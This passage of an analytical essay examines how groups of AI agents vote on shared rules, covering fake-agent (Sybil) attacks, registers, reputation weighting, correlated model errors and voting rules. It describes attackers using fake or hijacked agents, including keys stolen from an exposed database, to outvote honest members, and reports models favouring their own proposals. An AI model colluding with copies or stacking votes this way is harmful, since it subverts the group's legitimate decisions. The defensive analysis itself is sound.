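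Absent voters make the problem worse, because they may all oppose the proposal. Suppose 100 voters are on the roll, 20 of them fake, and 15 of the real ones don't vote. A change still needs 61 votes to guarantee that at least 41 of the 80 real voters want it, and the 65 real voters who take part can supply those votes. If 20 real voters stay away, only 60 remain, so even a unanimous vote falls one short. Meir and colleagues show that both aims are achievable only if 3s + 2m is less than 1, where m is the share of the roll that is real but absent. They offer 20% fakes and 20% absentees as a workable case, but those figures make 3s + 2m exactly 1, just outside the limit.

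If the absent voters hold the same mix of opinions as those who vote, the condition relaxes to 3s + m < 1. With 20 fakes and 20 absentees, a change would then need only 51 of the 80 votes cast, which ensures that at least 31 of the 60 real voters who took part support it. Meir and colleagues mention a participatory budgeting programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people voted. At that turnout the stricter condition fails even without any fakes. Turnout among agents could be much higher, since voting takes them little effort. But if one provider's servers fail and all the agents on its model miss the vote, the absentees are unlikely to hold the same mix of opinions as those who vote.

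### Who keeps the register?

A high threshold can tolerate some fake agents, but the group needs another way to limit their number. The most direct method is a register that names the principal behind each agent, so that the group can count principals. It is hard to tell whether two names belong to the same principal, and who could find out depends on the setting. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes settings where one organisation governs the agents, where several organisations run them under agreed rules, and where they meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

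Within one company, the register is easy to keep because the company already has a list of its departments, and a department cannot invent another one. Several companies could rely on official business registers, but these list subsidiaries as separate companies, so the rules would also have to cover common ownership. On the open internet, the keeper would have to verify that each principal is a distinct person, using identity documents, biometric scans or people who vouch for one another. This would give the keeper sensitive data and the power to turn people away. A dishonest keeper could also add fake principals, which no voting rule would detect. The group could require several members to approve each entry, and it could publish the list so that anyone can look for duplicates, but publication would reveal who is behind each agent.

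Authenticated delegation makes it harder to lie about who owns an agent. The principal uses a secret digital key to sign a statement giving the agent's name, what it may vote on and when its authority ends. Anyone can check the signature without trusting the agent. If nine agents carry Ben's signature, the group counts one vote for all nine. But the signature proves only that the holder of Ben's key authorised the agent. If Ben also has a key under another name, he gets a second vote, so the group still needs a register of distinct principals.

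Keys can also be stolen. Moltbook's exposed database contained the authentication key of every registered agent, and Wiz found that an attacker could take over any account with a single request. The attacker could then have voted with genuinely registered agents instead of creating new ones.

Some projects keep identity registers on a blockchain, where nobody can secretly alter an entry. Xia and colleagues describe proposed Ethereum standards for this. One provides registries for an agent's identity, reputation and validation, and another lets agents register themselves, undergo several checks and receive a risk score from 0 to 100. Only two of the 13 standards written specifically for AI agents had reached their final form. Xia and colleagues also model an agent formally as an identifier, a set of keys, a list of abilities, a reference to its base model and a level of autonomy. The model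 leaves out the owner, so a register of that sort can show that two agents are distinct but not whether they have different owners. That is not enough to stop one owner from voting through several agents.

A snapshot requires much less information. It applies the last section's fixed electoral roll to a single vote, so the keeper only has to record honestly when each agent joined. However, the attacker may write the proposal himself, in which case he can register copies for months and call the vote once enough of them are on the roll. Keeping idle copies costs almost nothing. Snapshots work better with a high threshold. Because the attacker can't add agents after the roll closes, the group can then check a random sample of the voters thoroughly, estimate how many voters are fake and set the threshold accordingly.

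Votes weighted by tokens need a similar safeguard. Otherwise, an owner could vote, move the tokens to a second account and vote again. Lenzi notes that coin voting requires holders to lock their tokens until the vote is over.

### Earning a vote through reputation

Weighting votes by reputation is meant to avoid the need to know who owns each agent. In Johnson's system, an agent's weight depends on its record and on how much other agents trust it. The record score starts at one half and is the share of the agent's past interactions that went well, such as contributions the group accepted. Trust spreads from a set of agents that the administrators have endorsed. New agents get a fixed minimum weight and gain more only by making contributions that pass review.

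Johnson argues that an attacker with m fake agents gains influence at most proportional to m times the minimum weight. This bound limits the influence of each fake agent but not the number of fake agents. If trusted agents have a weight of 1 and newcomers a weight of 0.01, more than 5,000 newcomers can outvote 50 trusted agents. Johnson acknowledges that an attacker with enough identities can exceed the influence of the legitimate agents, and that a waiting period for newcomers does little to stop a patient attacker. He also caps the weight of any single agent, but an attacker can stay below the cap by spreading their influence over several identities.

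The rules of the system also bar newcomers from reviewing contributions. If the same bar applies to voting, new fakes have no direct influence, and the attacker has to get them promoted. Each one must make useful contributions. That would take a human impostor real effort, but a capable agent can produce them in bulk. An agent's record also improves when it votes with the winning side, so fakes could gain standing on uncontested questions and use it later on an important one. Promoted fakes could then approve the work of new ones, unless honest reviewers outnumbered them.

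Johnson's argument that honest agents will end up with more reputation assumes that they already have most of the weight. He calls it circular, and presents it as a reason to expect an honest majority to last, not as a guarantee that one will form. He tested the system in a simulation with 100 simple agents that did not use language models. In the harsher version, in which only 25 agents were honest, 80.7% of the contributions that the system accepted were good, compared with 74.0% under an unweighted majority vote. This is evidence that reputation helps against a fixed number of bad voters. But nobody could create more agents during the run, so the simulation did not test a Sybil attack.

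Users of the system still have to trust its administrators, who choose the agents from which trust spreads. Voters can also gain trust from votes delegated to them, which fake agents could try to attract. Johnson concludes that reputation needs support from limits on how quickly anyone can create identities, registration costs for each operator, and software that looks for suspicious patterns of behaviour. A cost per operator again requires a register of operators. Looking for patterns doesn't, but the software has to treat agents that keep voting alike as suspects, and agents with different, honest owners may also vote alike because they run on the same base model.

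## How much is a majority worth when the voters share a base model?

Even if a group has kept out every fake agent, its voters may run on one base model, or on models trained on much the same text. Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't cover such voters, because it assumes independent errors. How much their majority is worth depends on how often they are wrong together.

### The effective number of votes

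The correlation of errors, r, measures this for a pair of agents. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions. Suppose each agent is wrong on 30% of questions. Two independent agents would both be wrong on 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3), and two agents with identical errors would both be wrong on 30%. At r = 0.4, the figure is 40% of the way from 9% to 30%, so both are wrong on 17.4%.

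A committee's average r shows how many independent votes its ballots are equivalent to. If a right vote counts as 1 and a wrong vote as 0, the average of the votes is the share of the committee that is right. This share varies from question to question, and its variance (the average squared distance from its mean) measures how much. If a single vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n, so the share varies little when a large committee votes independently.

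Correlated votes partly move together. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of voters adds rv to the variance of the total, which becomes nv + n(n − 1)rv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If m independent votes would spread equally widely, this must equal v/m, and therefore

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This m is the effective number of votes.

| Voters | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 |
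|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

The effective number of voters never exceeds 1/r, however many join. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, derives the formula and gives the example of a thousand voters at r = 0.1, whose effective number is about ten. The effective number describes only how widely the vote share spreads, so two committees with the same effective number can differ greatly in how often their majority is right.

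### Shared causes of error set a floor

Suppose that shared training misleads the agents on 20% of questions, and that each agent is right on 30% of those and 90% of the rest. Within each kind of question, the agents err independently. A single agent is then right 78% of the time (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9). A very large committee voting by majority gets almost every misleading question wrong, because most of its members do, and almost every other question right, so it is right about 80% of the time.

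| Agents | Misleading questions right | Other questions right | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 97.2% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 99.1% | 82.6% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 99.9% | 81.9% |
| 101 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 80.0% |

Small committees are slightly more accurate than very large ones. Five agents still get some misleading questions right by luck, and each agent added after the fifth lowers accuracy on those questions by more than it raises accuracy on the rest. Majority voting is at most 82.6% accurate at any committee size.

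The correlation of errors in this example is 0.34, so even an unlimited committee has an effective number of three. Three independent agents, each right 78% of the time, would reach a correct majority 88% of the time, eight points more often than the largest committee. If each agent were instead right on 60% of the misleading questions, the correlation would fall to 0.11, and a thousand agents would still have an effective number of only about nine. But on every question, more than half of them would probably be right, so the majority would almost never be wrong.

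Aksu proves the general rule that as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the probability that shared circumstances push each member's accuracy below one half. If they never push it that low, the error rate approaches zero, and correlation only slows its fall.

On some real questions, far fewer than half of the models answer correctly. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Only one model correctly answered a question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that, they explain, came after the models' training data. All 15 missed a question about the make-up of Congress whose correct option was a form of "none of the above", because models tend to pick a concrete, plausible answer. Adding a hundred more models with the same training cutoff and the same habit would not have helped.

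### How often do models err together?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement. Nine models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The models came from seven families, one per developer: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer.

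The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, and 67.5% for the average judge. Kohli also simulated nine judges who each kept their own error patterns on easy, medium and hard items but erred independently. Their majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

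Unanimous votes were much less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers, which rounds to none of the 319. Groups should be wary of near-unanimous votes, especially when the voters all run on the same model.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. To check, Kohli repeated the analysis on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the human labellers agreed, and the effective number rose only to 2.67. People's errors are also correlated, but less strongly, and Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. For the models, the figure stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on two more sets of sentence tasks and on RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the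 better of two AI answers.

The pattern also appears across hundreds of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two, so a register of base models would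 have listed them as different.

Copies of a single agent are the extreme case. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They assume that an agent approves when a hidden score falls on one side of a cut-off, and they estimate how strongly these scores correlate. The average correlation across different families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, was about 0.6. That corresponds to an r of about 0.41 for agents that approve half of the cases, close to Kohli's figure. For repeated runs of one model, the median correlation was 1.00, and a vote among three such runs was hardly better than a single run.

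Li and Hai also give a formula for the error rate of a committee of unlimited size. If each agent is right 80% of the time and the hidden scores correlate at 0.6, the committee is wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent. Their model assumes that a shared cause can always be strong enough to mislead most of the committee, so the predicted error rate stays above zero however many agents vote.

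### Do newer models or different prompts help?

Kohli's judges are no longer the strongest models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested newer judges on RewardBench and found that the most capable ones made fewer errors but shared more of them. Leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between judges from Google's Gemini family. At a correlation of 0.42, a panel of any size is worth at most 2.4 independent votes.

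The 15 models in the Colombian law test included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If all 15 had been right 75% of the time and had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

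Manrique and colleagues also report that 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, and they take this to mean that the models collectively know far more than is apparent from the vote. The figure is weak evidence for that, because each question has four options, and at least one of 15 agents guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

In a test on claims about scientific tables and figures, *SciTrue* (2026) added Claude Fable 5 to a committee that already included GPT-5.5. Accuracy rose from 95.6% to 96.2% on 352 items, or about two more right answers. *From Small to Large* (2026) had twelve models vote on medical questions. The vote cost 10.2 times as much as the best single model and was no more accurate.

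| Test | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the better AI answer | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| *From Small to Large*, medicine | 12 | 88.0% | 88.3% |

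The last column shows the model that did best on the same questions, which a group could not have known beforehand. A group with no record of its members' accuracy could still gain by voting, since the majority usually beats the average member. Correlated errors only partly explain why the majority loses to the best model, because weaker models can outvote a stronger one even if they err independently.

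Giving copies different instructions is an easy way to try to make them err differently. Nitarach (2026) tried this in *Model Capability Dominates*, using AIMO 3, an AI competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system chose each answer by a vote among eight attempts by gpt-oss-120b. With identical prompts, it solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs, which ranged from 34 to 42. Nitarach then instructed the model in some attempts to start with small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first. Three such mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38, which is no reliable improvement. When all eight attempts used the same alternative prompt, the scores were 37, 39 and 36.

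Nitarach explains the result by arguing that random variation between attempts had already made their errors independent, and he reports correlations below zero. But his formula estimates the correlation from the votes on one problem at a time. Whenever some attempts are right and others wrong, it simplifies to −1/(N − 1) for N attempts, or −0.143 for eight, however the votes split. The competition therefore shows that varied prompts did not raise the score, but not whether the errors were independent before or after the prompts were varied.

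Kohli measured the correlation across many questions, which avoids this problem. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding more randomness left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

### Voting by family

If agents on the same model make the same mistakes, a group could have the agents on each model settle on one answer, then give each model one vote. Suppose six of ten agents run on model A, two on model B and two on model C. The six agents on A would win an ordinary vote whenever they agreed, but with one vote per model, B and C together could outvote A.

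The table shows how often each method gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question. Errors in different families are independent, and a coin flip breaks ties.

| Case | Ordinary vote | Family vote |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a family always agree; every family is right 80% of the time | 80% | 90% |
| Members of a family always agree; A is right 90% of the time, B and C 60% | 90% | 79% |
| All ten agents err independently; each is right 80% of the time | 98% | 94% |

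Family voting helps in the first case because the six copies of A share one opinion. In the second, it lets two weak families overrule a strong one. In the third, it discards information, since six independent agents together know more than two do.

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 real models from eight families, including five from a single family, on questions about images. On one of the three tests, the best model was right but outvoted on 2.5% of the questions. Family voting raised accuracy on those questions by 26 percentage points but lowered it by 1.5 points on the much larger group that both the majority and the best model had got right, so the two effects almost cancelled.

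A version that gave accurate families extra weight gained 0.49 points overall on this test, but lost 0.60 points on a test that required reading text in images. The largest family was especially good at reading text, and the method had reduced its influence. A rule that only partly discounted large families gained 0.17 to 0.31 points on all three tests. Bugaud concludes that family voting should help if errors correlate more within families than between them, every family does better than chance, and the families differ in size.

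Model family is also a poor guide to which judges err together. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Grouping voters in the wrong way also reduces accuracy. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers whose error rates all rise together during a shared failure, and three team leaders who each report their team's majority. Grouping the workers doesn't help here, because the failure affects all of them equally. If each worker is wrong 30% of the time, the vote of the three leaders is wrong 12.0% of the time, compared with 9.9% for a direct vote of all nine workers.

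### Weighting votes by accuracy

For independent voters on a yes-or-no question, the best weight for each is the logarithm of its odds of being right. A voter who is right 90% of the time has odds of nine to one and gets a weight of 2.20, while one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% voter outweighs five 60% voters. This weighting helps when voters differ greatly in accuracy, but it ignores correlation, so five copies of a mediocre agent still get five times the weight of one.

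Kohli weighted the votes of his nine judges by their accuracy, estimated from questions with known answers. This raised accuracy on the first set of sentences from 72.0% to 72.2%. The judges were right between 64% and 72% of the time, so their weights barely differed. He also tried the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each voter's error pattern from the votes alone. It reached 70.7% on the same sentences, worse than a plain majority, probably because judges that make the same mistakes agree with one another and so look reliable.

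Across four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and the simulated independent one. A third method, which chose weights from the measured correlations, closed 20.6% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another. Kohli left it out of the 11% figure because it was unstable.

Kohli's experiments support a narrower claim than his conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from about two. He tested only three methods, and the effective number describes a vote in which every judge counts equally. Based on the table above, following the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on the second set of sentences and 41% on RewardBench. This requires knowing which judge is best, but a group that has scored its members on enough similar questions may do better to rely on one or two of them than to reweight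 them all.

### Fitting the threshold to the correlation

A group may also change how many votes a proposal needs. Li and Hai argue that it should require more votes if accepting a bad proposal does more harm than rejecting a good one. The protection from the extra votes depends on how correlated the agents' errors are. Suppose each of five agents has a 25% chance of approving a bad proposal. If they err independently, all five approve it about once in a thousand times. If they are exact copies, all five approve it 25% of the time, and changing the threshold makes no difference.

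Correlation can even make unanimous approval a bad sign. Suppose ten agents vote on a rule. If the rule is good, each agent independently approves it with 80% probability, so all ten approve 11% of the time. If the rule is bad, there is a 20% chance that it contains a loophole none of them can see, in which case all ten approve. Otherwise, each approves with only 10% probability. Unanimous approval is then almost twice as likely for a bad rule as for a good one, while exactly eight approvals almost certainly mean that the rule is good. Li and Hai show that this can happen when agents err together more on bad proposals than on good ones.

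They tested fitted thresholds on committees drawn from their 28 models, using half of the items to estimate accuracy and correlation and the other half to measure the result. Their loss is the share of good cases a committee rejects plus the share of bad cases it accepts, with the second share weighted by how much worse or more common bad cases are. Majority rule had a loss of 60.25. A threshold that accounted for this weighting but assumed independent votes lowered the loss to 52.50, and adding the measured correlations lowered it to 50.77. Adding the correlations changed the threshold in 41% of cases, but four fifths of the improvement came from accounting for the weighting.

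These tests used items with known answers, which a group voting on its own rules rarely has. The group could instead record its agents' predictions and score them later. Before adopting a $100 spending limit, for example, each agent could predict whether the limit would make the money last until 6 p.m., and the group could check that evening. But it would need hundreds of scored predictions to estimate correlations well. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 questions.

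### Recruiting voters that differ

The direct remedy is to find agents that make different mistakes. Using different models instead of copies of one helps, because repeated runs of one model make nearly all the same mistakes. Further gains are harder. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation, from 0.39 to 0.20, would make nine judges worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2, but he leaves open whether differently built models, specialised training or human voters could achieve this.

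A voter's errors can differ from the others' because it is less accurate, so adding it can lower the panel's accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that leading models and open-weight models shared fewer errors across the two groups than within them, but a mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok models. In *SciTrue*, combining the three strongest earlier models got 72.2% of the items right, while pooling all eight models available at the time got 66.2%.

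Weak models sometimes help. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, the best committee of five included a very small model, Qwen-3.5-0.8B, and was right 92.5% of the time, against 90.0% for the best single model. But *BioEVAL* searched all possible committees and scored them on the same 359 questions, so the gain of nine answers is the most that voting could have achieved. *SLMJury* (2026) ran a similar search among small models used as judges, and the best jury of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 points.

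### When voters agree for good reasons

All of these remedies reduce the influence of voters who agree, but voters may agree because they are right. Two independent agents that are each right 95% of the time give the same answer to 90% of yes-or-no questions, while two that are each right 60% of the time do so on only 52%. A group that discounted voters simply for agreeing would therefore penalise its most accurate ones. The effective number should instead be based on correlated errors, which the group can measure only on questions whose answers it eventually learns.

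Even a discount based on errors can silence voters who have good reasons to agree, as happened in Bugaud's test to the model family that was better at reading text. In a vote about a fact, though, this objection is only practical, because an agent serving as a reviewer has no claim to equal influence over the result. The group should use the discount only if it makes the group right more often.

The formula doesn't suit votes about interests, because if each ballot accurately reports what a department wants, there is no shared error to correct. Suppose eight of ten departments want a spending limit and two oppose it. The eight use agents on the same base model, and the other two use unrelated models. With r = 0.39, the formula would count the eight ballots as 2.1 votes against the opponents' two, so a four-to-one majority would become almost a tie only because eight departments had bought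 the same product. The discount would also reward departments for switching to an unusual model, and it would weaken any group of people whose similar circumstances lead them to want the same thing.

Shared errors can still enter such a vote if the model misreads its principals in the same way. For example, the eight departments may have given vague instructions, which the model tends to interpret as support for limits. Because the mistake is about what each department wants, the group can correct it by asking them. Discounting the votes would instead reduce the influence of every department using that model, including those whose wishes it had reported correctly.

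When a proposal involves both kinds of question, a group could put them to separate votes. The agents would first forecast whether the limit would make the money last, with each forecast weighted by the agent's record. Each department would then cast one full vote on whether it wanted the limit, given the forecast.

For the second kind of vote, a group may still want to know whether a few blocs control everything. Voting-bloc entropy, a metric proposed for DAOs, sorts voters into blocs whose interests lead them to vote alike across many ballots, then measures how evenly power is spread among the blocs. The entropy is the sum, over all blocs, of each bloc's share of the voting power times the base-2 logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. If ten departments with equal votes form blocs of six, two and two, the entropy is 1.37 bits, the same as for about 2.6 blocs of equal size. Ten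 departments that each vote their own way would give 3.32 bits, and a single bloc would give zero.

The measure doesn't change anyone's vote, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A low value is a sign that one bloc can pass whatever it likes, so the group might require a supermajority or protect certain minority rights. But it doesn't show why the bloc exists. The departments may share a real interest, one owner may control them all, or their common base model may lead their agents to vote the same way. A group can test for the model's influence by giving the same departments' instructions to agents on another base model. If the ballots stay the same, the agreement probably comes from the departments. If they change, at least some of it came from the model.

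## Which voting rules suit language models?

Majority rule is the obvious way to count votes between two options. With three or more options, different counting rules can pick different winners from the same opinions. The rule also has to suit how language models fill in ballots, which differs from how people do.

### How language models fill in a ballot

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of human and language-model voters. In a previous experiment, 180 students in Zurich had chosen among 24 city projects with a budget of 60,000 Swiss francs. The researchers gave the same list to 180 agents running on GPT-4 Turbo and 180 running on LLaMA-2 70B. Voters used four kinds of ballot: approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, ranking their top five, and dividing ten points among projects.

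The students' collective ranking of the projects changed little between ballot types. Yang and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average across ballot types was 0.81 for students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. Reversing the order of the list changed LLaMA-2's collective ranking so much that τ fell to −0.2. GPT-4's ranking changed less, but some of its least popular projects rose sharply when the researchers kept the order and reversed the projects' ID numbers. Individual agents still gave convincing reasons for their votes, so the problem was visible only in the totals. The students never saw a reversed list, so the experiment doesn't show whether people are less sensitive to order.

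The agents' ballots also varied less. Students approved anywhere from two projects to all 24, while GPT-4's approvals clustered around five. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its output more random, from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the average difference between ballots from 0.44 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The match with the students' ranking hardly changed (0.39 to 0.37), so the extra variety was mostly noise.

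Much newer models have replaced both, so the exact figures are out of date. But a group can easily test its own agents by repeating a vote with the options shuffled. It can also give each agent the options in a different random order, so any preference for a position in the list cancels out.

Models may also favour their own proposals. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents proposed laws for dilemmas about AI, and each voted for one proposal, possibly its own. In groups of ten different models, most models voted for themselves in 15% to 33% of rounds, compared with 10% if they had voted at random. In groups of five copies of the same model, Llama 2 did so in 87% of rounds and Qwen3 in 74%, compared with 20% at random.

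The scoring may explain part of this. A winning proposal earned ten points, but every agent earned five if the vote was tied or everyone voted for themselves. Five agents that always voted for themselves would each get five points a round, while a group that always elected someone would average two points each. Voting for oneself was therefore a good strategy for a group of copies, whether or not the models worked that out.

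Other experiments found a self-preference that points don't explain. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to favour the name of whichever model they took themselves to be. A model that prefers its own work may be right, and *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) separates cases where independent judges agree that the model's own summary is better from cases where they don't. Removing names from proposals is a simple precaution. Banning votes for one's own proposal makes sense for factual questions, but in a vote about interests, an agent's own proposal may be the one that suits its principal best.

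Seeing other ballots can mislead a model badly. In *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had a model answer exam questions after seeing ten other agents' ballots. When those ballots were random, Qwen 2 72B scored 39.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 69.7% when it saw no ballots. GPT-4 fell only from 75.6% to 70.9%. Agents should therefore vote at the same time, and their ballots should stay secret at least until everyone has voted.

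### The rules in use

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 52 multi-agent systems and found that most either let one agent decide or used plurality, in which each agent names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Plurality is simple, but it counts only first choices.

Approval voting lets each agent support as many options as it likes. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested it with three agents that discussed a question and then voted on their three answers, and it performed badly. On MMLU, 59% of discussions still had no winner when they reached the five-round limit, because the agents approved almost everything and the answers tied. The ballot listed each agent's answer separately, so two identical answers could also have tied with each other. In the Zurich experiment, GPT-4 approved few options, which suggests that other models may approve too little.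 A clearer instruction might help, such as "approve every option that you prefer to the current rule".

Under score voting, agents rate each option and the highest total wins. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, this made weaker models less accurate. Mistral 7B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 71.0% with one agent to 53.1% with ten, while GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU rose from 75.6% to 80.7%. Cumulative voting gives each agent a fixed number of points to divide among the options. LLaMA-2 often handed out more than its ten points, so software should reject ballots that exceed the limit.

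Under ranked rules, agents order the options by preference. The Borda count gives points for each position, such as two for first place, one for second and none for third. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers each of those votes to the ballot's next choice. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time and accepts the results in order, starting with the largest majority. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it ignores the narrowest of the three results.

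Consensus rules replace the ballot with a discussion that ends when enough agents agree with the current answer. Kaesberg and colleagues tested thresholds of more than half, two thirds and all of the agents.

### Experiments that change only the rule

Kaesberg and colleagues compared four voting rules with three consensus rules, using the same agents and tasks for each. All the agents in a discussion ran on the same model, either the 8-billion-parameter or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The table shows average scores for each type of rule, leaving out approval voting because it often failed to produce a winner. The last column shows the scores of a single 70B agent that reasoned step by step.

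| Task | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B | One agent, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General exam (MMLU) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| Harder exam (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
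| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that voting is better for reasoning tasks, by 13.2 points on average, and that consensus is better for knowledge tasks, by 2.8. Both figures come from the small model. The 13.2 depends heavily on the murder mysteries, where voting led by 26 points and the small model failed to follow its instructions under consensus rules. The large model followed them, and the gap disappeared. With the large model, voting's average lead on reasoning tasks shrinks to 4.4 points, nearly all of it from reading comprehension, and consensus leads by only 0.7 on knowledge tasks. The single agent beat both types of rule on four of the six tasks.

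The experiment also changed the length of discussion along with the decision rule. Agents had to discuss a question for three rounds before they could vote, but they could reach consensus in the first round. Voting took 3.38 rounds on average and consensus took 1.42. In a separate test on StrategyQA, more discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy, so the voting rules may have done better with less discussion.

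How the agents prepared for the vote mattered more than most differences between rules. When each agent wrote its own first answer before seeing anyone else's, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points on average. When agents could see one another's answers after each round but not discuss them, it rose from 58.3% to 65.7%. An earlier master's thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), also tested letting a judge agent choose the answer, which worked well on logic tasks. Small changes in the information available when the decision was made had little effect.

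Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of the voting rule more cleanly. Ten agents running the same model each ranked the possible answers without discussion, and the researchers counted the same ballots under six rules. They tested eight models on three exams. Voting could raise accuracy substantially. GPT-4 scored 75.6% on MMLU with one agent, 82.5% with plurality and 81.9% with each of the other five rules. But the choice of rule hardly mattered. The best and worst rules never differed by more than 2.3 points for any combination of model and exam. Nearly any rule picks the same answer when ten copies of one model mostly agree.

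Theory also gives a reason to use simple rules for factual questions. One can treat each ballot as a noisy reading of the truth and look for the answer that makes the ballots most likely. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) cites a proof by Conitzer and Sandholm that if voters err independently, only a consistent rule can find that answer. A rule is consistent if two groups that choose the same option when voting separately also choose it when voting together. Plurality and Borda are consistent, while instant-runoff and ranked pairs are not. Agents' errors are correlated, however, so the proof supports starting with a simple rule but doesn't guarantee that it's the best one.

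### Near-identical proposals

Exam questions come with a fixed list of different answers, but agents that make rules write the options themselves, and agents running on the same model tend to write similar drafts. Suppose the ten agents with the $1,000 budget are choosing among three drafts. Draft A limits each agent to $100 a day until 6 p.m. Draft B sets the same limit but ends it at 5 p.m. Draft C allows $500 each. Six agents want a strict limit but split evenly between A and B, and the other four want C.

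| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 4 | C | A | B |

Under plurality, C wins with four votes to three each for A and B, although six of the ten agents prefer both strict drafts to C. This could happen by accident, or a supporter of C could write draft B to split the opposing vote.

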